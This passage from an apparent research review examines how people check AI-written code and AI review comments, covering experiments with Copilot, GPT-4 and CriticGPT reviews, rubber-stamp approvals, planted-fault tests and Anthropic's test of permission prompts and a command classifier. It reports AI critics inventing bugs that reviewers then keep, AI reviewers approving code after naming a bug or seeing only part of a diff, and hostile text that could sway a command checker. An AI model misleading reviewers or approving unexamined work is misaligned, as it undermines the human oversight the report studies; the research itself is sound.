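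Tang and colleagues tested whether it helps to know that a machine wrote the code. They recruited 28 people from a university and had them fix 12 bugs in three small Java programs, all in code generated by Copilot. They told half the participants where the code came from. Those participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others (p = 0.04). They also searched the code more and reported a higher workload. Of the 14 people in the other group, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI system wrote the code.

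Everyone in this experiment had been told to check the code, so the improvement came on top of whatever effort that instruction produced. Even the informed group left more than 40% of the bugs unfixed. Participants mostly checked by running the program and looking at the output, about 7.5 times per task, and used a debugger far less. Many also looked back and forth between the code and the comment that had prompted Copilot, to see whether they matched.

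Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, separated the effect of an AI label from the quality of the code. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files in up to ten minutes each. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, and the researchers added some faults. They labelled certain passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and rotated the labels, so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked.

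The participants looked longer at labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one passage of 25 lines, and about five seconds, or a third, for six lines of nested conditions. It made little difference on very short or simple passages. But the participants' eyes moved equally far between resting points with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues treat this distance as a measure of thoroughness, because people who read closely move their eyes in small steps. By that measure, the participants spent more time on labelled code without reading it more closely, although many said they had been more thorough.

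This is weak evidence about reliance, because the researchers did not measure whether the participants found the faults. Extra time may help even if the eyes move in the same way, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Participants may therefore have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which is a useful check but can only reveal where the code departs from the instruction. If the shop's developer had asked an assistant for free delivery "from 50 euros" on the website, the code would have matched her prompt, but the invoices would still have been wrong.

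The gap between what reviewers say and do also appears with other kinds of label. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed patches marked as high or low priority. They spent different amounts of time on the two kinds and rated the high-priority patches as better, but reported that priority had not influenced them. The paper's description of its method includes a passage that seems to belong to a different experiment with Copilot, so its figures may be unreliable.

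Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone knows which lines a developer has read before accepting them. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype from the programming-tools company JetBrains that estimates this with an ordinary webcam. The prototype could show a developer which parts of a file she has skipped, but not whether she understood the parts she looked at.

### Developers who distrust the code and don't always check it

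The largest recent survey figures come from Sonar, which sells software that checks code. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is based on answers from 1,149 developers in October 2025. It states that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, while only 48% always check their AI-assisted code before committing it. The headline of Sonar's press release (2026) shortens the second finding to "Only 48% Verify It", omitting the word "always".

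That headline overstates the survey's findings. The 48% completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". The other 52% gave weaker answers, from "somewhat agree" to "completely disagree". A developer who checks everything except spelling corrections in help texts might choose "somewhat agree". The 96% figure has the same problem, because it includes everyone who trusts the code somewhat. In the same survey, 95% reported spending at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output.

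Still, about half of the developers did not claim to check consistently, even though doing so would make them look good, so actual checking is probably less consistent than the 48% suggests. Effort is a likelier reason than unawareness of the risk, since 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code according to 38% of the developers, and less according to 27%.

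The amount of code to check has also grown since the early experiments. Sandoval's assistant could suggest a few lines at a time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's own coding agent, reports that a single prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. They relied on Claude for the other 80% unless they later checked the result.

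### Whether experience protects against over-reliance

In a study by Perry and colleagues, people with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs on the encryption task, compared with 22% for people without it. On the database task, the figures were 7% and 25%. On the signing and folder tasks, the two groups copied at about the same rate. Copying is a rough measure of whether people notice wrong suggestions, because an output can be right, and a person can copy a wrong one and then repair it.

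People who had taken a security class wrote somewhat more secure code across all five tasks (p = 0.049). That estimate combines people with and without the assistant, so it shows that knowing about security helps people write secure code, but not whether it helps them resist bad suggestions. Testing that would require comparing how much the assistant harms beginners and experts, with enough people in each group.

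In Anthropic's data, expertise seems to help. Sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user appeared to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or higher. Experts also delegated more work. Each of their prompts set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

A language model rated each user's expertise, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. People who caught mistakes were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, which could explain part of the link between expertise and success. The ratings applied to a particular task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Passing tests don't rule out over-reliance either, as the participant who tested the signing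 code shows.

In Khojah and colleagues' interviews, experience sometimes led to more trust. A test manager with six years of experience expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people, and reported paying little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare, although eye tracking showed that the manager spent longer on it. A developer with two years of experience was less trusting and searched the labelled code for faulty logic that tests might miss. Two people are too few to establish a pattern. In Sonar's survey, junior developers were more likely than senior ones to say that AI code takes more effort to review, which could mean that they check more or that they find it harder.

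There is some evidence that knowing the subject of a suggestion, such as encryption, helps a developer judge it, but very little evidence that years of programming alone help.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Distrusting AI code and leaving some of it unchecked need not be a contradiction. If a suggestion is wrong with probability e, a check catches a share d of the errors, an error that gets through costs L minutes, and the check takes k minutes, then checking pays on average when

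e × d × L > k.

Suppose 2% of suggestions are wrong, a check catches 60% of the errors, and an error takes two hours to find and repair later. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 120 minutes on average, or about a minute and a half. If the check takes five minutes, a team that required it for every suggestion would lose more time than it saved. A developer who skips it will accept a few wrong suggestions over time, and each of those is a case of over-reliance, but skipping the check may still be sensible.

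The calculation changes if a few errors are very serious. Suppose 19 out of 20 errors still take two hours to deal with, but the twentieth exposes customers' data and takes 500 hours. The average loss rises to about 27 hours, and a check now saves more than 19 minutes, even though the assistant is still right 98% of the time.

A developer is unlikely to learn the risk of accepting AI suggestions unread from her own work. If one suggestion in a thousand contains a severe error, she has a 90% chance of encountering none in her first 100 suggestions, and each week without one seems to confirm that checking is unnecessary. Even after 1,000 unread suggestions, more than a third of developers would have encountered no severe error. The stakes are already high in many places, since 58% of the developers in Sonar's survey said that their teams use AI for business-critical or mission-critical services.

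The argument for skipping checks also assumes that the person who saves the five minutes bears the loss from any errors. In the shop, the developer saves the time, while customers receive wrong invoices and support staff deal with the complaints. If she bears only a tenth of the loss, checking is worth less than two minutes to her, and she will skip a five-minute check that would save 19 minutes in total. Her choice is reasonable for her but bad for the shop. Better information about error rates wouldn't change it, because she isn't misjudging the risk.

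A company can respond by making the developer answer for more of the loss or by making checks take less effort. Automated tests reduce k, and the developer can save her reading for code that handles money, personal data or access rights. But an easy check is useful only if it can catch the errors that matter. The participant who tested whether the signing code worked had no chance of catching the security flaw that way (d was zero), even if she had run the same tests ten times.

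## How AI comments steer human reviewers

When an AI reviewer has already commented on a pull request, the human reviewer has to judge those comments and look for any problems they missed. The comments can affect where the reviewer looks, what he believes about the code, and how soon he stops looking.

### Three effects that look alike

Suppose the AI reviewer posts two comments on the shop's new delivery rule. One is a request to replace the number 50 with a named constant. The other is a false warning that the order total can be missing. Neither is about invoices. The colleague deals with both comments and approves the change with the invoicing bug still in it.

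Anchoring would explain this if the comments kept him focused on nearby lines, so that he never thought about other parts of the shop. Automation bias would explain it if he took the lack of AI comments about invoices as a sign that they were fine. It would also explain why he repeated the false claim about the order total after opening a file that contradicts it. Or he may have made less effort, skipping his usual search for other copies of the rule because the two comments on the page made the review feel finished.

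Reviewers miss the bug in each case, so counting missed bugs can't separate the explanations. To test for anchoring, a researcher could move a comment to a different file and see whether reviewers' attention follows it. To test for automation bias, she could plant false comments and count how many reviewers accept despite having seen contrary evidence. She could also tell half the reviewers that the AI system had read only one file. If they then search the other files harder, they had been treating the lack of comments there as evidence that the code was fine. Reduced effort should show up as shorter reviews and unopened files.

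### Reviews that start from GPT-4's comments

On this question, later papers most readily cite the experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, and analysed 72 reviews of small programs such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. There were six programs of 75 to 528 lines, each in a Java and a Python version, and the researchers planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Most of the issues concerned maintainability and the rest were functional errors, roughly the mix that Mäntylä and Lassenius had found in human reviews.

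The developers worked under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, they had no AI review. In the second, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or extend. For the third, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that a machine had generated it.

| Average per review, unless stated otherwise | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
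|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

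Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. (The averages in the table give 81%, probably because the 89% is an average of the percentages in individual reviews.) They wrote longer reviews than developers working unaided but found no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues on a three-point scale. Planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's help led to more low-severity findings but no more high-severity ones. The two raters agreed only modestly, and "high-severity" is relative here because many planted issues concerned structure or documentation. But GPT-4 did miss some obvious bugs, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

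The researchers also conclude that developers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed out. Developers without AI help commented on a wider variety of lines, as the table shows. In one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where only one of them commented, while three reviewers who started from GPT-4's review raised only three such issues. When a team assigns two people to a change and both start from the same comments, they are more likely to overlook the same things, even if they never talk to each other.

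However, the researchers measured where people commented, not where they looked. If three developers all keep the same nine comments, their reviews overlap even if each read every line carefully.

The planted issues are a better test. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of them. Unaided developers found half of the whole set, so if developers given GPT-4's reviews had kept its 42% and found half of the rest, they would have ended up with about 71%. They ended up with 50%, so they found only about one in seven of the issues GPT-4 had missed. Anchoring would explain this, but so would GPT-4 finding the easy issues and missing the ones that unaided developers also miss. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and its estimate is rough. Given the standard error in the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue.

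### What the complete review adds

Developers given the complete review, which represents ideal AI comments, kept essentially all of the comments but took no less time than unaided developers. The time differences pointed towards longer reviews, but none was statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reading, understanding and double-checking each comment takes up the time developers save by not searching for problems themselves.

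This is evidence against reduced effort, and so are the issue counts. Unaided developers found about two of the four planted issues in an average program, so nearly six of the 7.7 issues they reported were other problems. Developers with the complete review reported 5.6 other problems, so a short, accurate list of comments evidently didn't stop them from searching for more. But the complete review listed every planted issue, so this condition didn't test whether they would overlook a serious bug outside the list.

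The study also can't show automation bias, because all the comments were true. A developer who checked each one and a developer who believed them all would have submitted the same review. The 89% figure for GPT-4's comments has a similar weakness, since the researchers counted the comments developers kept and rated their severity but didn't report how many of those comments were false.

The 89% is also far above RevMate's acceptance rates at Mozilla and Ubisoft. One likely reason is that GPT-4's comments stayed in the review unless participants in the experiment deleted them, whereas reviewers had to choose to post RevMate's. The participants also had no colleague who would have to deal with a trivial comment.

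Some features of the experiment limit how far its results apply today. The developers reviewed whole programs they had never seen, but a team's reviewer usually reads a change to partly familiar code. GPT-4 saw only the program text, whereas current AI reviewers can search a repository and run code. Some of the developers may never have used an AI reviewer before and had no chance to learn how far to trust this one. The researchers also warn that 24 reviews per condition may have been too few to detect real effects.

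### When a comment works as a reminder

An earlier experiment suggests that steering can help reviewers. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether a human reviewer's comment makes the next reviewer overlook other kinds of bugs. They had 85 developers each review one of two Java changes online. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from a previous reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The experiment measured how often these developers found the other two bugs.

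| Bug still to be found | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1: same type as in the comment (missing value passed in as input) | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Change 1: different type (wrong result) | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Change 2: same type as in the comment (wrong result in an unusual case) | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Change 2: different type (missing value) | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

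Only the top row shows a clear effect. When reviewing code, Java developers rarely check whether a function's inputs might be missing, because they expect the calling code to handle that. One comment about a bug of this kind led most of them to look for another. Developers already look for wrong results, and a comment about one made little difference.

Spadini and colleagues found that seeing an existing comment did not significantly harm reviewers' search for other bugs, and they see no reason to hide reviewers' comments from each other. But in both code changes, developers who saw the comment found the other type of bug less often (67% compared with 82% in the first change, and 59% compared with 64% in the second). Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers argue that a much larger sample would still have shown only a trivial effect, but a real fall from 82%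 to 67% would matter in practice. The experiment makes it less likely that existing comments greatly distract reviewers, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

Spadini's result is compatible with that of Tufano and colleagues. The developers in Spadini's study saw one accurate comment about a bug, while GPT-4's reviews listed about nine issues, many of them minor. A single comment leaves most of the reviewer's attention free and can prompt a question he would not otherwise have asked. In the shop, a comment that the rule for gift vouchers also exists in two places might lead the colleague to the invoicing code, while a comment about the name of a constant would not.

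Reviewers' attention is easy to shift even without comments. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug in a file when that file came early in the review. Ordinary automation may also shift attention. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) compares six open-source projects with an earlier study of a different review system, and reports that adopting automated GitHub workflows moved reviewers' attention from test code towards production code. The paper warns against blaming AI for every change in reviewers' focus.

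### CriticGPT and the bugs it invented

Better evidence on false comments comes from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT was meant to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for its training, but their task resembled code review.

To get code with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle errors into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors described each bug as if they had just caught it in review, and these descriptions served as the ground truth. They also ran an AI critic on the code and were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs harder for both people and AI to find. A second set of answers contained errors that ChatGPT had made itself and that a person had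 already noticed.

Other contractors then reviewed the code, some alone and some with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per answer. Raters who didn't know who wrote each review scored its completeness and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught many more of the inserted bugs alone than contractors did alone. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors found fewer mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the Python libraries involved. They regard the contractors as typical of the people OpenAI employed for this work and expect that some people could do better than the models.

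Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments, and their main contribution was to remove bad ones. They seldom added comments of their own. As in the experiment with GPT-4's reviews, this could be anchoring, or CriticGPT may have already found most of the problems they could find.

Contractors working with CriticGPT didn't remove all of its nitpicks and invented bugs. Reviews by people alone had the fewest, reviews by CriticGPT alone had the most, and reviews by the pairs fell in between. Contractors with the critic's help therefore submitted false or petty claims that they probably wouldn't have written themselves, although they could have run the code to check. This is closer to automation bias than anything Tufano and colleagues measured, but it isn't proof, because the results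 combine invented bugs with nitpicks, and a contractor can leave a nitpick in place without believing anything false.

A further test shows how hard it is to tell persuasion from correction. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its comment in view, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any comments, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. Part of the difference must come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Much of the rest is presumably real errors that the first contractor missed. But some people may have marked an answer down because the comment sounded confident, and the comparison can't show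 how many did.

CriticGPT is now a historical system. It read short pieces of code without access to other files, and its training was meant to make up for weaknesses that newer models mostly lack. Newer models' comments are more often valid, so a reviewer who keeps most of them will more often be right but will get less practice at catching the false ones.

### Newer evidence

Later experiments cover parts of the question. Engineers at Meta ran a randomised trial in October and November 2024 of a tool that drafts a code change in response to a reviewer's comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when reviewers could see these drafts, because the reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. The slowdown disappeared when the team collapsed the drafts for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author. The tool produced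 patches rather than review comments, but as in the complete-review condition, the extra machine output gave reviewers more work.

*Intuition to Evidence* (2025), by contrast, cites a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant cut the average duration of a pull request's review by 23%. The two results may not conflict, since a review can finish sooner if the first feedback arrives sooner, even when the reviewer spends just as long reading. A shorter review could also mean that reviewers put in less effort. Ruling that out would require knowing whether the engineers still found the same bugs.

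Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment tested AI labels rather than AI comments. However, they also cite a study in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch was automated. Eye tracking could settle much of the argument about anchoring because it records where reviewers look even when they find nothing to comment on.

The most optimistic account is that AI comments free reviewers for more important work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Among the 322 who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they now put more effort into verifying that a change solves the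 right problem. Some interviewees said they could review at a high level because they trusted the AI reviewer to deal with smaller defects.

If this is accurate, AI comments steer people toward work where they are more useful than machines. The shop's colleague might ask what the owner wants the delivery rule to do everywhere, and that question would expose the invoicing bug. But Newman and colleagues asked developers about their own attention, which people can misjudge, as many of Khojah's participants apparently did. The shift also helps only if the AI reviewer catches the small defects, because a human reviewer who has moved on to design will no longer look for them.

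Recent papers still treat the effect of AI comments on human reviewers as an open question. Yang and colleagues tested current AI reviewers on CRBugBench, but they rely on the GPT-4 experiment to warn against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-authored pull requests affect reviewers' automation bias, fatigue and skills.

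### How reviewers want the help delivered

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) asked developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar when they would like to see an AI system's findings. The researchers first interviewed seven employees, who complained of late reviews, oversized pull requests, missing background and constant interruptions. They then built an assistant on OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the change, the rest of the code and the ticket describing what the change was for.

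Ten developers each reviewed two real pull requests from the company. For one, the assistant opened with a summary and a list of possible problems, and for the other it responded only when the developer asked it something. The researchers designed the second version partly in response to the finding by Tufano and colleagues that highlighted lines draw attention away from other lines.

Most of the developers preferred getting the summary and findings at the start, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some preferred the silent version for code they knew well. One would let the assistant do most of the reviewing on small, low-risk changes. Another thought it would help most in teams where people skim a change and write that it looks good.

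One developer felt "a bit colored" by the assistant's suggestions and worried about missing something else while concentrating on them. Others found its lists too long and had trouble telling important findings from minor ones.

Aðalsteinsson and colleagues studied preferences and didn't measure how many bugs the developers found, so the study can't show which version leads to better reviews. There is reason to doubt that the preferred version does, because developers most wanted the assistant to go first when they didn't know the code, which is also when they are least able to notice what it has missed or got wrong. For example, a developer new to the shop would welcome a list of findings about the delivery rule but wouldn't know that the invoicing code has a copy of that rule.

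### Reviewing first and reading AI comments afterwards

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code before they see an AI review. They didn't test this, and neither did the WirelessCar study, although one of its participants proposed something similar. Spadini and colleagues considered having human reviewers write their comments without seeing each other's, as referees for scientific journals do. They rejected the idea because reviewers would report the same bugs twice and learn less from one another. Those objections are weaker for AI comments, since a program can remove duplicates and doesn't need to learn from the discussion.

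Outside code review, researchers have compared showing people AI advice before and after they make their own judgment. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had made their own assessment first, as an earlier study had also found. But it cites one experiment in which committing to a provisional answer improved predictions only marginally, and another that detected neither anchoring nor any difference in performance. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), people answered before they saw any advice, and seeing it still improved their accuracy in all four datasets.

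A drawback of deciding before seeing AI advice is that people may stick to their own answer. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which summarises this research, experts who decide first use AI advice less, even when the AI is more accurate. People who see the advice first are faster and more confident, but more prone to anchoring.

How much this matters depends on how good the AI reviewer is. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 bugs, and a person working alone finds half of them, including half of those the AI reviewer misses. Suppose also that a person who starts from the AI comments keeps all the valid ones but finds only one in seven of the remaining bugs, the rate suggested by the planted issues.

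| Bugs the AI reviewer finds | AI comments first | Person first, then accepts all valid AI comments | Person first, then rejects half of the valid comments on bugs he missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 71 | about 60 |
| 72 | 76 | 86 | 68 |

If the AI reviewer is as weak as GPT-4 was in 2024, it is better for people to review the code before reading the AI's comments, even if they are reluctant to accept them. If the AI finds 72 bugs, reviewing first is better only if people accept most of the comments they then read. A person finds 50 bugs alone and the AI's comments could add another 36, but reviewing first loses its advantage if the person rejects more than ten of those. The assumptions favour reviewing first, because the figure of one in seven may reflect how hard the remaining bugs are to find rather than anchoring. In that case, a person who reviewed first would miss most of them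 too.

Strong anchoring can even make the person useless. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyses a mathematical model in which an algorithm proposes a shortlist and a person picks the best item from it. If the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, because the person only reproduces the algorithm's choice with errors. Code reviewers can also delete false comments, as the contractors did with CriticGPT's, but they too need some judgement of their own to contribute anything.

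Having the human review first also has a practical drawback. AI comments usually arrive within minutes, and if they are held back until the reviewer finishes, he spends time on problems the author could already have fixed. A team can avoid this by showing the comments to the author at once and hiding them from the reviewer. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors work through an AI review before they submit a change, and one of the WirelessCar developers thought the assistant more useful at that stage than during the review itself. The reviewer then reads improved code without AI comments directing his attention, and can open any unresolved ones after writing his own. He may still be less careful because he knows an AI has already reviewed the code, and he misses the occasional comment that would have reminded him of something.

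Teams could also vary when reviewers see the AI comments. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a system that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right about a case, and asks the person to answer first when the estimate favours the person. In code review, the owner of the invoicing code would read the change before seeing any AI comments, while a newcomer would see them at the start. This arrangement would fit the preferences at WirelessCar, though a newcomer would still need someone else to catch what the comments left out.

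A team can also separate the summary from the findings. The WirelessCar developer who worried about being influenced by the assistant wanted to have it explain the change, then look for problems unaided, and only then ask it whether there were any others. *Who Should I Trust* cites a study in which people thought more analytically when they saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation. But a summary can also mislead. If the assistant wrote that the shop's change "makes delivery free from 50 euros", the colleague might assume that this now applied to the invoice too. "Changes the delivery rule on the website" would be more accurate, and might prompt him to ask where else the rule applies.

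## What counts as a rubber-stamp approval, and how common it is

An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer examined the change less thoroughly than people who rely on the approval assume. GitHub's record of an approval doesn't show how closely the reviewer looked.

To apply this definition, we need to know what the approver did and what other people believe the approver did. We can't identify a rubber stamp by checking whether the change contains a bug. Most changes are fine, so most rubber-stamped changes are too, and a reviewer who reads every line can still approve a change with a bug in it.

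People who rely on the same approval may also interpret it differently. In the shop, the colleague read the diff, asked for a named constant and approved. His approval was genuine but mistaken if the team takes an approval to mean that someone has read the diff. If the owner takes it to mean that someone has checked what customers will pay everywhere, it was a rubber stamp to the owner. The team could prevent this misunderstanding without any extra reviewing by writing down what an approval means.

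### Five hard cases

Suppose a developer takes ten seconds to approve a one-line fix to invoicing code she wrote. Her colleagues take the approval to mean that someone who knows the code has read the line and thought about what depends on it. She has done both, so her approval isn't a rubber stamp. It would be one if she had approved a 400-line change in the same ten seconds, because she couldn't have read it properly in that time.

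A reviewer who approves a change after reading only the AI's summary is rubber-stamping it if his colleagues think he read the code, even if the summary is accurate. He could avoid this by writing that he read only the summary, so his colleagues can decide whether that is enough.

If a human reviewer approves a change because the AI reviewer found nothing, the team believes it has two checks but has only one. If he copies the AI's verdict, every bug the AI missed gets through with two approvals. In practice, he may read the diff but less carefully than usual, so a rubber stamp can be a matter of degree.

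The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers AI reviewers too. If an AI reviewer receives only the first part of a long diff and approves the whole change, developers who assume it read everything are relying on a rubber stamp. A partial view is less of a problem when people know about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker for its coding agent's commands that isn't given the files or web pages the agent has read. The company withholds them because hostile text in them could influence the verdict. A model that names a bug and approves the code anyway, as some did in Mahmud's test, makes a different mistake, since it did examine the code.

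In the last case, a machine approves a spelling correction in the shop's help pages under a published policy that no person needs to read such changes. This is a delegated approval, and it doesn't mislead anyone who knows the policy, because they don't expect a person to have looked. An outside auditor who assumes that a person made every approval could be misled, unless the record shows which approvals came from the machine.

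### Why the usual indicators mislead

A manager looking for rubber-stamp approvals usually has only activity logs, which don't record what the reviewer understood or what colleagues assumed. Each common indicator flags some careful reviewers and misses some rubber stamps.

| Indicator | Careful reviewer it flags | Rubber stamp it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short time to approval | The expert with the one-line fix | A reviewer who ignores a change for two days, then approves it unread |
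| Approval without comments | Someone who checked a clean change thoroughly | Someone who writes "looks good" on everything |
| Many lines read per minute | Someone checking that a tool renamed a function correctly in 2,000 places | Someone who leaves the page open over lunch |
| High approval rate | Someone whose colleagues submit good work | Someone who rejects every tenth change over a trifle |

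Extreme values can still be conclusive, since nobody reads 2,000 lines of new payment code in ten seconds. Most approvals are far less clear-cut.

The number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully a reviewer examined the code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft in which 447 software engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained between two and four planted bugs. Comments were optional at first, and some engineers left none even on code with bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment. A company that adopted this rule would eliminate approvals without comments, whether or not anyone read more code.

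Many comments also have little to do with judging the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) sorted people's comments on reviewed pull requests in GitHub repositories where both AI agents and people submit changes. On the agents' pull requests, 26% of the comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. The researchers put most of the rest into a single "human review" category, which includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

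The approval rate depends mainly on the quality of what people submit. If two changes in 100 deserve rejection, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. With 50 changes a month, the perfect reviewer would reject none in about 36% of months, and the two reviewers' records for those months would look the same.

### Planting known faults

A team can test its approvals more directly by putting a known fault into a change and seeing whether the reviewer approves it. The team then doesn't have to guess how well the reviewer examined the change from the comments or the time spent. Review time can mislead because an expert may read quickly and still catch the fault, while an inattentive reviewer may leave the page open over lunch and miss it.

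One missed fault is weak evidence that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, but several in a row are much stronger evidence. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of planted faults and a reviewer who barely looks catches 10%. The careful reviewer misses any given fault 20% of the time, so a single miss could easily be bad luck. The chance of missing three in a row is 0.8% (0.2³) for the careful reviewer and 73% (0.9³) for the other.

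The result also depends on which faults the team plants. *The Specification as Quality Gate* reports experiments in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of several short functions. Claude found textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule for century years, in every run. Other bugs broke rules that nobody could infer from the code. One function marked an aircraft as due for maintenance only when it had reached its limits for both flight hours and flight cycles, although either should have been enough. Reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of such bugs, depending on how obscure the rule was. A person could read every line and still miss the aircraft bug, so a team that wants to detect rubber stamps should plant faults that anyone who made the expected examination would notice, and keep the harder ones for testing skill.

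The test also needs clean changes, to measure false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of the checks on AI-written scientific code, using 65 changes with planted defects and 69 clean ones. Depending on the model, the AI reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 clean changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most clean changes. Most of their objections to the clean changes identified real weaknesses, so "clean" means only that nobody had planted a defect.

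Reviewers should also give reasons, because a rejection can be correct by luck. In the same project, another model checked the reasons given for 46 correct rejections and found that 44 named the planted defect.

Planting faults at work has drawbacks. Someone has to make sure none of them reaches customers, and reviewers may resent colleagues who submit bad code on purpose. A team can reduce the resentment by announcing that tests will happen without saying when, but reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual, which makes the results less typical of ordinary reviewing.

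### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The largest planted-fault test here concerns single commands rather than code review. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that for many customers a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, would make this decision by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents Anthropic's evidence for the switch, so the company was evaluating its own product.

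In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than commands. They probably do, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else, whereas most commands are routine steps in work she has already asked for, so people could approve 97% of the prompts even if they read them carefully.

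The experiment shows that most people weren't reading carefully. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

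We can use the 13.6% to estimate how many approvals were rubber stamps. Suppose testers who didn't read the command always approved it. If those who read it recognised the danger 90% of the time, about 15% of testers read it. If they recognised the danger only half the time, 27% read it, and almost three quarters still approved without reading. The share of readers could be higher if some read the command and approved it because nothing important could break in a test environment.

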